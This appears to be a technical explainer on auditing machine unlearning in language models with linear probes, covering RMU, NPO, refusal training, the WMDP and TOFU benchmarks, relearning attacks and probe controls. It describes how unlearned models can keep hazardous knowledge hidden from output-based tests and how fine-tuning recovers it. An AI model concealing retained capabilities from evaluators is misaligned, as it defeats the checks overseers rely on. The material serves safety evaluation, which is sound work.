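# Linear probes on hidden states as predictors of knowledge recovery in unlearned language models

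## Unlearning, hidden states and the question a probe is asked

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Two concerns motivate this work on language models. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to demand deletion of their data, some of which has ended up in training text. Models also learn information that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would resolve both concerns, but it is usually too expensive, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues note in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024).

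Researchers therefore start from the finished model (the *original model*) and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of data. The *forget set* is the text whose knowledge the model should lose, and the *retain set* is the text whose knowledge it should keep. The result is the *unlearned model*. Ideally, it would match a *retain-only model*, which was never trained on the forget set.

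An unlearned model can answer questions no better than chance and still contain the forgotten facts. To look for them, auditors train a *linear probe*, a small classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal vectors.

### From a question to answer probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. A transformer, the standard design for such models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, then passes the vector through a small neural network called an MLP. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a 100-token question produces 3,200 hidden states, and anyone who trains a probe has to choose among them.

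Only one of them sets the next word directly: the final hidden state of the last token, written $R$. The model computes

$$V = WR + b, \qquad P(Z=i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, $b$ is a constant vector, and $V$ holds one score per token, called a logit. The right-hand formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities for the next token $Z$. On a four-option question, the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the largest logit after the prompt. Random guessing gives an average accuracy of 25%, called the *chance level*.

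Multiplying hidden states from lower layers by the same $W$ is usually called the logit lens. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle multiple-choice questions, treats this as equivalent to stopping the model early. The logit lens is a *fixed readout*, a method that decodes hidden states with the model's own weights and no training on answers. A linear probe instead learns its own weights from labelled questions.

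A probe's result also depends on which token it reads. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that the position of the winning option can be decoded immediately after the model processes the last option, while the answer letter becomes decodable closer to the point where the model outputs it. So a probe might detect that the third option is correct at a token where nothing yet corresponds to "C".

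### Two ways to score at chance

If an unlearned model scores 25% on virology questions, the facts may be gone from its weights, which is called *removal*. In *suppression*, a middle layer may still separate the right option from the wrong ones, but later layers disrupt that signal before the model chooses an answer. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) describes suppression as a "cover layer" filtering out content still present in the parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes intermediate cases in which training has weakened the knowledge in the representations without erasing it, so part of it may come back.

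In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) consider the case where some direction $v$ in the space of hidden states makes every entry of $Wv$ equal to the same number $\lambda$. Adding $v$ to $R$ then adds $\lambda$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it because $e^{\lambda}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A model could therefore encode the answer along $v$ without changing its output probabilities.

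Their theorem covers the approximate case. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $C$ the context, and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for each answer. If the entries of $Wv$ all lie within $\varepsilon$ of a common constant, then

$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another), $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, a measure of its spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$. The number $\varepsilon$ depends on the output matrix, while the spread depends on the layers below, so one can shrink the leak at the output to nothing and leave the hidden state as informative as before.

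This is a fairly loose possibility result. It assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the context, conditions on the context in one bound but not the other, and leaves open whether unlearning ever finds such directions. For multiple-choice scores, though, the algebra gives a stronger result than the theorem. Only four rows of $W$ affect the score, so at most three of the hidden state's thousands of dimensions can change the differences between the four logits, and movement in the others leaves the score unchanged.

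*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a practical test for telling suppression from removal. Unlearning fails the test if some method recovers significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them only on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects cannot teach a model virology, so any virology accuracy recovered by training on them must come from something already in the weights.

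### What the unlearning methods change

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers a loss $L$, the average negative log-probability of the correct answer tokens. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set. Used alone it tends to wreck the model: Zhang and colleagues saw general ability fall quickly to zero and the outputs turn to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They trace it to the fact that the push on an example does not weaken once the model has forgotten it, so the weights keep drifting. *Gradient difference* (GradDiff) adds a term for the retain set. In the form that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use as a baseline, with $S_F$ the forget set, $S_R$ the retain set and $w$ the weights, training minimises

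$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

The retain term steadies the model, but the forget term still has no floor. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) supplies one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{S_F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in the original model, $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when $r=1$. With $\beta=1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so the example then has little further effect on training. Users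 of NPO normally add a retain term too.

NPO is adapted from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected responses, while refusal training with DPO uses both. Łucki and colleagues, who include DPO as a baseline for ordinary safety training, had GPT-4 write questions from hazardous documents. For each question they set one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred response and the correct option as the rejected one, and they reversed the preference on harmless questions. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable on their data and instead fine-tuned the model directly on variants of "I do not know the answer". Both objectives concern what the model writes, so a model could satisfy either one perfectly and still retain every fact.

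*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the hidden states themselves. Let $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ be the hidden state of token $t$ at a chosen layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ the same hidden state in an untouched copy of the original. Before training, the method draws one random unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ and keeps it fixed. For a forget text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens and a retain text $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens, the losses are

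$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The forget loss drags every token of hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which later layers cannot process properly. The retain loss holds hidden states on harmless text where they were. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues set $\ell=7$, $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$, and used Wikipedia text as the retain set.

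RMU changes only the MLP weights in layers $\ell-2$ to $\ell$, which for Zephyr are layers 5, 6 and 7. Any facts stored in other layers therefore stay there, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". RMU is also awkward to audit because its training target is defined on the same vectors that a probe takes as input, whereas GradDiff, NPO and refusal training alter those vectors only as a by-product of changing the output.

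### WMDP, TOFU and MMLU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option questions written by specialists, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It excludes sensitive and export-controlled material and tests knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, so a high score indicates risk but doesn't prove that the model could help build a weapon. Li and colleagues unlearned only the biology and cybersecurity parts. The biology forget set consists of the scientific papers behind the questions, and the unlearning method does not use the questions.

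TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is less realistic than a test on real knowledge but easier to control. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all of them, then apply an unlearning method to erase 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Since the model learns the invented facts only through that fine-tuning, building a true retain-only model takes little compute. The same base model is fine-tuned again without those authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the probabilities the two models assign to wrong answers relative to right ones on the forget set. A high p-value means that the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from one that never learned the facts. WMDP has no such reference model because models learn the knowledge it tests during pretraining on a vast body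 of text.

To check for collateral damage, evaluators mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

By these measures RMU looked like a success in 2024. On Zephyr-7B it cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions (WMDP-Bio) from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The damage was less contained than the MMLU average suggests, since accuracy on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. The 31.2% on WMDP-Bio is also somewhat above chance, because guessing on 1,273 questions would typically score within about 1.2 points of 25%. Some of the excess could be test-taking skill, as a model that never learned any virology might still rule out an implausible option or two. Without a retain-only model, it is hard to say what a model that never learned the material would score.

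Łucki and colleagues compared RMU, NPO and DPO on Zephyr-7B. They took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice, so that a refusal would not hide a preference for the correct one.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9 | 49.7 |

DPO has the lowest biology score, although its objective doesn't train the model to lose the knowledge. It also lowers the MMLU score the most. A model trained to decline to answer looks, on WMDP-Bio alone, as thoroughly unlearned as one whose internal representations RMU has scrambled.

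### The forecasting question

For anyone who has to decide whether to release an unlearned model, what matters is what happens afterwards. Users may fine-tune it on new data, and *relearning* is the experiment that imitates them: fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much forgotten knowledge returns. *Recovery* is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{original} - \text{before}}$$

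If relearning raised the RMU model from 31.2% to 50%, it would recover 18.8 of the 32.5 points lost in unlearning, or 58%. The speed of recovery also matters, because knowledge that returns after ten training steps poses a different problem from knowledge that takes ten thousand.

Relearning experiments take a lot of compute, and an auditor cannot try every dataset that a user might. It would therefore be useful to predict how much knowledge will come back, and how fast, from how well answers can be decoded from the unlearned model's hidden states. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that earlier audits of hidden states never tested such predictions, because researchers compared the scores only with the same model's behaviour at the same moment. They expect a link because they think relearning mostly reconnects knowledge that has lost its route to the output,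 so knowledge that is still closer to that route should need less training. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about relearning based only on the model's state before relearning starts.

Arguments on this subject often run together three claims that need separate evidence. Take one of TOFU's invented authors, who writes historical fiction.

The answer is *decodable* if a classifier that takes the unlearned model's hidden states as input picks out "historical fiction" more often than chance on questions left out of the classifier's training. This is the only one of the three that a probe tests directly.

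The model *uses* the answer if that part of the hidden state affects its output. Showing this requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one model into another and checks whether the output changes. Information that a probe can decode can have no effect on the output, and the silent directions described above would be an extreme case.

The answer *will return* if relearning recovers it, and recovers more than a retain-only model learns from the same fine-tuning, since that model might learn some of the material from scratch. Song and colleagues separately measure access with a fixed readout, causal depth with patching, and revival by relearning on some forgotten authors and then asking about others.

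Fine-tuning may recover knowledge that a linear probe cannot decode from an unlearned model's hidden states. Li and colleagues report that linear probes on their RMU models did barely better than chance. But when they applied an early version of RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score. The comparison is imperfect because the probed models were different and the forget set itself could have taught the model some of the answers.

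## Training a linear probe on an unlearned model

A probe may score near chance, as Li and colleagues' probes did on their RMU models, because the answers are missing from the hidden states. It may also score low because the auditor read the wrong token, used too few questions or fitted the classifier badly. Most of these mistakes lower the score, so a badly built probe tends to make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

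### From questions to saved hidden states

The audit needs questions with known answers on the topic that unlearning targeted, such as the 1,273 in WMDP-Bio. The correct answer should appear in each of the four positions about equally often. Otherwise a probe can beat 25% accuracy by always choosing the most common position, without using the hidden states. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, present each question with its options in several orders to balance the positions. They studied ordinary models, but the precaution also applies to unlearned ones, provided that all orderings of a question stay together in either the training set or the test set.

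Each question then becomes a prompt. Li and colleagues' template opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about biology, then gives the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". Wording matters, so Park and colleagues tried 32 templates (four instructions, two answer formats, four sets of option symbols) and kept the one whose answers spread most evenly over the options. In an audit, it is probably safest to choose the template using the original model and reuse it unchanged on the unlearned model, so that any difference between the two comes from their weights.

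The auditor runs every prompt through the unlearned model once, with its weights frozen, and saves the hidden state of one token after every layer. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so the saved states for WMDP-Bio contain about 167 million numbers, or roughly 670 megabytes at four bytes each.

Probes are usually trained on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, here the colon after "Answer", because the model predicts the answer letter from that token's final hidden state. Scripts often select the wrong token, since shorter questions in a batch are padded and the last token may be padding. Layer numbers can also be off by one, because common software counts the input embeddings as layer 0. RMU offers a check for both errors. On Zephyr, it changes only weights in layers 5 to 7, so hidden states after layers 1 to 4 must match the original model's, apart from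 rounding. If they differ, the script has an error.

### The four-way probe and its loss

Let $h$ be the saved hidden state for one question at one layer, with components $h_1,\dots,h_{4096}$. The auditor standardises each component with its mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ over the training questions alone:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

The probe turns $z$ into four scores, one per option, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

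$$a = Gz + g, \qquad P(y=k\mid h) = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{a_j}}$$

Here $y$ is the position of the right option, $G$ is a $4\times 4096$ matrix of weights and $g$ holds four intercepts. Fitting means finding the $G$ and $g$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid h_i) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert G\rVert^2$$

over the $N$ training questions. The first term is the average negative log-probability of the right answer. It starts at $\log 4\approx 1.39$ when $G$ and $g$ are zero and every option gets 25%. The second term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength $\gamma$ the auditor chooses. The language model itself never changes.

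For Zephyr, the probe has $4\times 4096 + 4 = 16{,}388$ parameters. Park and colleagues point out that, for probes of this kind, adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix shifts all the scores equally and does not change the probabilities. The probe therefore has only $3\times 4096 + 3 = 12{,}291$ free parameters, including the intercepts.

The probe still has far more parameters than the training data can determine. Half of WMDP-Bio gives about 636 training questions, each with 4,096 features. Suppose we assign the 636 answers at random and want the probe to score 10 for the assigned option and 0 for the rest. For each row of $G$, this gives 636 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, counting the intercept. Unless the hidden states happen to be linearly dependent, the equations have a solution for every one of the $4^{636}$ (about $10^{383}$) possible assignments. A probe can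 therefore get every training question right even when the answers are random. The same is true for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, since half of the 1,987 questions is only about 993.

Only accuracy on held-out questions counts, and that is noisy too. Accuracy from guessing on the 637 held-out questions has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a single probe that scores 28% is unremarkable. With five-fold cross-validation, the auditor fits five probes, each on about 1,018 questions, and tests each on the remaining fifth. All 1,273 questions then count towards the score, which lowers the standard deviation to about 1.2 points.

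Regularisation matters because many solutions fit the training questions. With $\gamma=0$ and a perfect fit, multiplying $G$ and $g$ by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the result depends on when the optimiser stops. A very large $\gamma$ shrinks $G$ almost to zero, and the probe then predicts the most common answer position. The auditor should try several values of $\gamma$ and choose among them by cross-validation within the training questions. Park and colleagues instead train for up to 1,000 passes over the data and keep the version with the best accuracy on separate validation questions, which also limits overfitting.

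### Why RMU's large activations call for standardisation

RMU works largely by increasing the norm of hidden states on hazardous text. In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues steered these states in a "novice-like" direction, but their later tests indicated that the method worked because of the larger norm and that the direction mattered little. On Yi-34B, a larger open model, they show that the norm on hazardous text grows sharply after about 200 training steps, while states on harmless biology and computing text stay close to the original model's. The target norm $c$ is 300 for Yi-34B but only 6.5 for Zephyr-7B, so an auditor should measure the growth on each model rather than estimate it from another.

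If unlearning multiplied every hidden state by 10 and changed nothing else, a probe on the raw, unstandardised states could make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large. Its penalty would be a hundredth as large, so the same $\gamma$ would regularise it a hundred times more weakly than the original model's probe. When there are more features than questions, weaker regularisation makes it easier for the probe to memorise the training questions, and its held-out accuracy may fall even though every answer is as decodable as before. Larger features also affect the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, the step in $G$ grows with the features and the resulting change in the scores grows with their square, so a rate that suits the original model can make the fit unstable on the unlearned one. Dividing each feature by $s_j$ removes both problems.

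RMU also pulls every token of hazardous text towards the same vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Subtracting $m_j$ removes the part of that pull that all the questions share, which has no bearing on which option is right. Standardisation can't remove the rest. If RMU pulls some questions further along $\mathbf{u}$ than others, that variation stays in the data, and it affects nearly every feature because Li and colleagues draw the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ between 0 and 1. An auditor can estimate the direction from the average difference between the two models' hidden states, project it out and refit the probe. If the score then rises sharply, the pull was hiding a signal that was still there.

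### What other designs test

A four-way probe at "Answer:" predicts the position of the correct option, so it succeeds only if the model has already compared the options and encoded the position of the best one at that token. An unlearned model might keep a fact but no longer make this comparison. Wong and colleagues found that models encode the answer's position and its letter at different times, so four-way probes at the end of the last option and at "Answer:" can give different results.

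In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train their four-way probe on output logits, again training on half the questions and testing on the rest. Their method, ECO, does not change the model's weights. A separate classifier flags prompts on the forbidden topic, and the system then corrupts those prompts' embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). They assume that users can get text and logits but not hidden states, so a probe on logits is suitable. The probe would detect a system that had only shuffled its answers, for example by giving B the top score whenever A is right.

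The logits are $V = WR + b$, where $R$ is the final hidden state, so any linear function of the logits is also a linear function of $R$. A linear probe on the whole vocabulary's logits is therefore a probe on the last layer, and one on the logits of the four answer letters can use at most four dimensions of $R$. Such a probe reveals little about what the weights store, as ECO shows. ECO corrupts the prompts that a classifier flags but leaves every fact in the weights, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who holds the weights can skip the classifier. An auditor has to decide whether to save hidden states with the corruption on, which tests the service, or off, which tests the original model.

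Another design drops the four options and classifies single answers as correct or incorrect. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) use it in *LUMOS* on OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training text is public, without any unlearning. They pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, save the hidden state of each pair's last token, and fit a logistic regression (the two-class version of the softmax probe) on standardised features at every layer. Each label applies to a single answer, so the model doesn't need to have compared any options. But the prompt contains the answer being classified, so this tests recognition.

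How the design scores its probe matters as much as what it reads. Ye and colleagues report the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave 84% to everything, right or wrong, would score 84% on this measure, and an uninformative one trained on balanced pairs would score about 50%. They also train a second classifier that scores all four options and picks the highest, which makes 25% the chance level. The two measures can look very different on the same model, here the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2:

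| Questions | Model's own accuracy (%) | Average score on correct answers (%) | Accuracy when ranking four options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities named once in the training text | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| News after the training data ended | 33.9 | 60.9 | 34.6 |

On the news questions, the ranking classifier does no better than the model's own answers, so the 60.9% is not good evidence of hidden knowledge. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values across measures and mostly compare ranks. For unlearning, ranking all four options is better because it has the same chance level as the model's own accuracy.

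Ye and colleagues take the incorrect answers for training the probe from the model's own wrong outputs where there are any, and otherwise pick another option at random. An unlearned model gets most questions wrong, so nearly all its incorrect answers would be its own mistakes, while many of the original model's would be random options. A fair comparison requires using the same incorrect answers for both models.

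### Splitting the questions and choosing the layer

Li and colleagues train the probe on half the questions and test it on the other half. If two questions about the same fact fall in different halves, the probe can learn something about the test question from the training question. This is a bigger problem for probes that classify answers as correct or incorrect. For example, if "historical fiction" is labelled correct in a training question about one of TOFU's invented authors, the probe can learn to score that phrase highly when it appears in a test question. A repeated fact helps a four-way probe less, because the label is only the position of the correct answer, which the question writer can shuffle.

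The remedy is to put all questions about one fact or entity on the same side of the train/test split. For TOFU this means splitting by author. Forgetting 20 authors gives 200 questions on each side, but forgetting two gives only 20. Guessing on 20 four-option questions has a standard deviation of almost 10 points, so a probe trained and tested on so few questions could easily miss knowledge that remains. On WMDP-Bio, an auditor could hold out an entire category, such as the 228 questions on viral vector research, and train on the other 1,045. This is a harder test because the probe must find a signal for correctness that carries over to a new topic.

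Li and colleagues fit one probe per layer and report the accuracy of each. This curve is informative for RMU because the states before layer 5 are unchanged, so any drop relative to the original model's curve cannot begin before layer 5. Ye and colleagues instead choose one layer by its AUROC on a development set, which is the probability that a random correct pair scores higher than a random incorrect one. If the auditor reserves 136 of the 636 training questions for the development set, the accuracy of a guessing probe on them has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the choice between neighbouring layers is partly luck. Choosing the layer on the test questions is worse, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be above chance even when no layer encodes the answers, and this bias needs its own correction.

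The layer where a probe works best in the original model may not be the best one in the unlearned model. Park and colleagues find that probe accuracy in ordinary models rises steeply around the middle layers. RMU may do the most damage there, and unlearning could leave a usable signal only in earlier or later layers.

### Refitted and transferred probes

A *refitted* probe learns its weights from the unlearned model's own hidden states. It can find the answer along any direction, including one the original model never used, so it measures whether the answer is linearly decodable after unlearning. Because it trains on labelled answers from the forgotten topic, some of its success may come from those labels rather than from the model.

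A *transferred* probe learns its weights on the original model. The auditor freezes $G$, $g$, $m_j$ and $s_j$ and applies them to the unlearned model's hidden states for held-out questions. It measures whether the answer still lies along the old directions. Success is strong evidence that unlearning left them largely intact, because no part of the probe adapted to the unlearned model. Failure is harder to read. Suppose unlearning adds one constant vector $\delta$ to every hidden state. The probe's scores become

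$$a' = a + G\,\frac{\delta}{s}$$

where the division is component by component. The extra term is the same for every question. If it is large, the probe picks the same option every time and falls to about 25%, although each question's answer is exactly as decodable as before. A refitted probe absorbs the shift in its intercepts. Recomputing $m_j$ and $s_j$ on the unlearned model, which takes no labels, also fixes it. Neither means nor intercepts help the transferred probe if unlearning has rotated the hidden states, whereas a refitted probe can learn the rotated directions.

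| Transferred probe | Refitted probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | The answer is still there, at least partly along the old directions |
| At chance | Above chance | Unlearning has moved or shifted the signal, and a linear readout can still find it |
| At chance | At chance | No linear signal at this token and layer that these questions suffice to detect |
| Above chance | At chance | Probably too few questions to find a faint signal afresh, though the old weights still pick it up |

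A third option is to train the probe on the unlearned model's hidden states for harmless questions and test it on the forgotten topic, so that training uses no labelled answers from that topic. Evidence from ordinary models suggests that such a probe will often fail for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Park and colleagues used probes from one dataset to steer a model's hidden states on another, then measured how much more often the model's answers agreed with a probe's. Many of these transfers had little effect. One that worked was from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to questions about age stereotypes. Agreement rose by 5.7 points, even though the second set had three options instead of four and used different option symbols.

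Fitting the same probe design to the original model gives a baseline score. On factual questions, this baseline should be close to the model's own accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, Park and colleagues found that a refitted probe beat the model's answers by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA but by only 0.2 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. WMDP-Bio is more like the MMLU questions, so a probe on the original Zephyr should score somewhere near 64%. If it scores 40%, the probe is too weak to use in an audit, and a chance score on the unlearned model would be very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

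## Controls that test whether the probe reads the model's knowledge

A probe can score well on an unlearned model that no longer encodes the answers. It might learn from its training labels that long options tend to be right, or rely on general biology that unlearning was never meant to remove. The auditor might also report only the best of 32 layers, whose score may be high by chance. If a probe scores 38% on WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25%, the auditor has to work out how many of the 13 extra points come from the material that unlearning targeted. A control does this by running the same probe in conditions where that material can't help.

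### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. The probes scored about 97%. But many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by memorising each word's usual tag, even if the hidden states contained no grammatical information.

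To measure how far such memorising could go, Hewitt and Liang invented a *control task*. Each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) draws one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test data counts as an adverb. Grammar can't predict these labels, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

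$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising rather than from finding more information in ELMo. This result is a major argument for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags right. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining MLP probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay did, but only at some settings.

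Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

### Why random labels do little on exam questions

Control accuracy has a ceiling. If a share $s$ of the test tokens are words that also appeared in training, and $c$ is the chance level, then

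$$\text{control accuracy} \le s + (1-s)\,c$$

In running text $s$ is close to 1 because words repeat. Each WMDP question occurs only once, so $s=0$ and the ceiling on control accuracy is 25%. A probe that memorised all 636 training questions would still be guessing on the 637 held-out ones. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 25%, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. Control accuracy would be the same for a linear probe, a large MLP or a lookup table, so the control no longer shows which probes are prone to memorising.

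*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, omits control tasks because its combinations of word and target letter do not repeat between training and test. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) runs one on V\*Bench, a four-option test for models that process images, by giving each question a fixed random letter. At the hidden state from which the model decodes its answer, selectivity (the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's) is above 25 points. If the control probe scored about 25%, the real probe scored above 50%, which is good evidence that the answer is decodable from that state. The paper also concludes that the result is not an artefact of the type of probe, but this doesn't follow, because a much more powerful probe would score 25% on the same control.

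Selectivity can be hard to interpret even when each word type has a fixed control label. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control probe cannot predict labels for words missing from its training data, and on some tasks selectivity exceeds the real probe's score, which requires a control score below zero. On two tasks about sentence structure, selectivity is negative at every checkpoint. In these tasks, the random label depends only on the word, which is easy to decode, while the real label depends on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity therefore partly reflects how hard the two sets of labels are to learn.

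The one good use of random labels in an audit is to test the train/test split. Suppose an auditor assigns each of TOFU's authors one of four letters at random and labels all 20 of that author's questions with it. If questions about the same author fall on both sides of the split, a probe can learn which author goes with which letter and score far above chance (25%). If the split is by author, the probe should score about 25%. Shuffling labels question by question would miss the leak, because an author's questions would no longer share a label.

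### Controls that do discriminate

The controls below catch different mistakes, so an audit needs several of them.

| Control | What it rules out | What can still fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on shuffled labels | Script errors, an uneven answer key, luck in choosing a layer | Any real regularity in the questions |
| Give the probe only the answer options, or only their text | Options that are guessable without the question | General knowledge that helps with the question |
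| Probe the input embeddings | Answers predictable from the words before any layer processes them | Guessing that relies on the model's layers |
| Probe the original model | A probe too weak to find knowledge that is certainly there | Shortcuts, which work on the original too |
| Probe a retain-only model, or one pretrained on filtered data | Everything a model could know or guess without the forget set | Accidental differences between training runs |
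| Train on retained subjects, test on the forgotten one | Answers learned from the forgotten topic's labels | Shortcuts that work in every subject |

Labels are usually shuffled as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which permutes the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. If the code is sound, the probe should then score at the base rate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested ten permutations on models trained on small formal tasks. On one task, where a token's position alone gives a baseline accuracy of 24.23%, average control accuracy stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, while real probes reached 100%.

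Shuffling the labels removes every link between them and the hidden states, including irrelevant ones, so a probe can easily beat this control. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to separate passages a model had memorised from unmemorised paraphrases in the same style, and tested them on held-out passages. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%. They then trained probes to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. In the middle layers, these probes reached roughly 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B. Anyone using only shuffled labels would have mistaken this above-chance accuracy for memorisation. Rupa and Andy subtract the paraphrase probe's accuracy from the memorisation probe's at each layer, which leaves an average gap of 19 points on GPT-2 Medium and 30 on Mistral-7B.

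### Questions that a model can answer without the knowledge

WMDP-Bio has the same weakness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the benchmark's questions right. When they gave three large open models only the answer options, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. They classify the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models got right this way as answerable by shortcut, and keep the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

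The robust subset reduces shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them. The best guesser, Llama 3.3 70B, got about 696 questions right without seeing them. The subset excludes 405 of those, so the model still gets about 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. The other two guessers drop to 29% and 27%.

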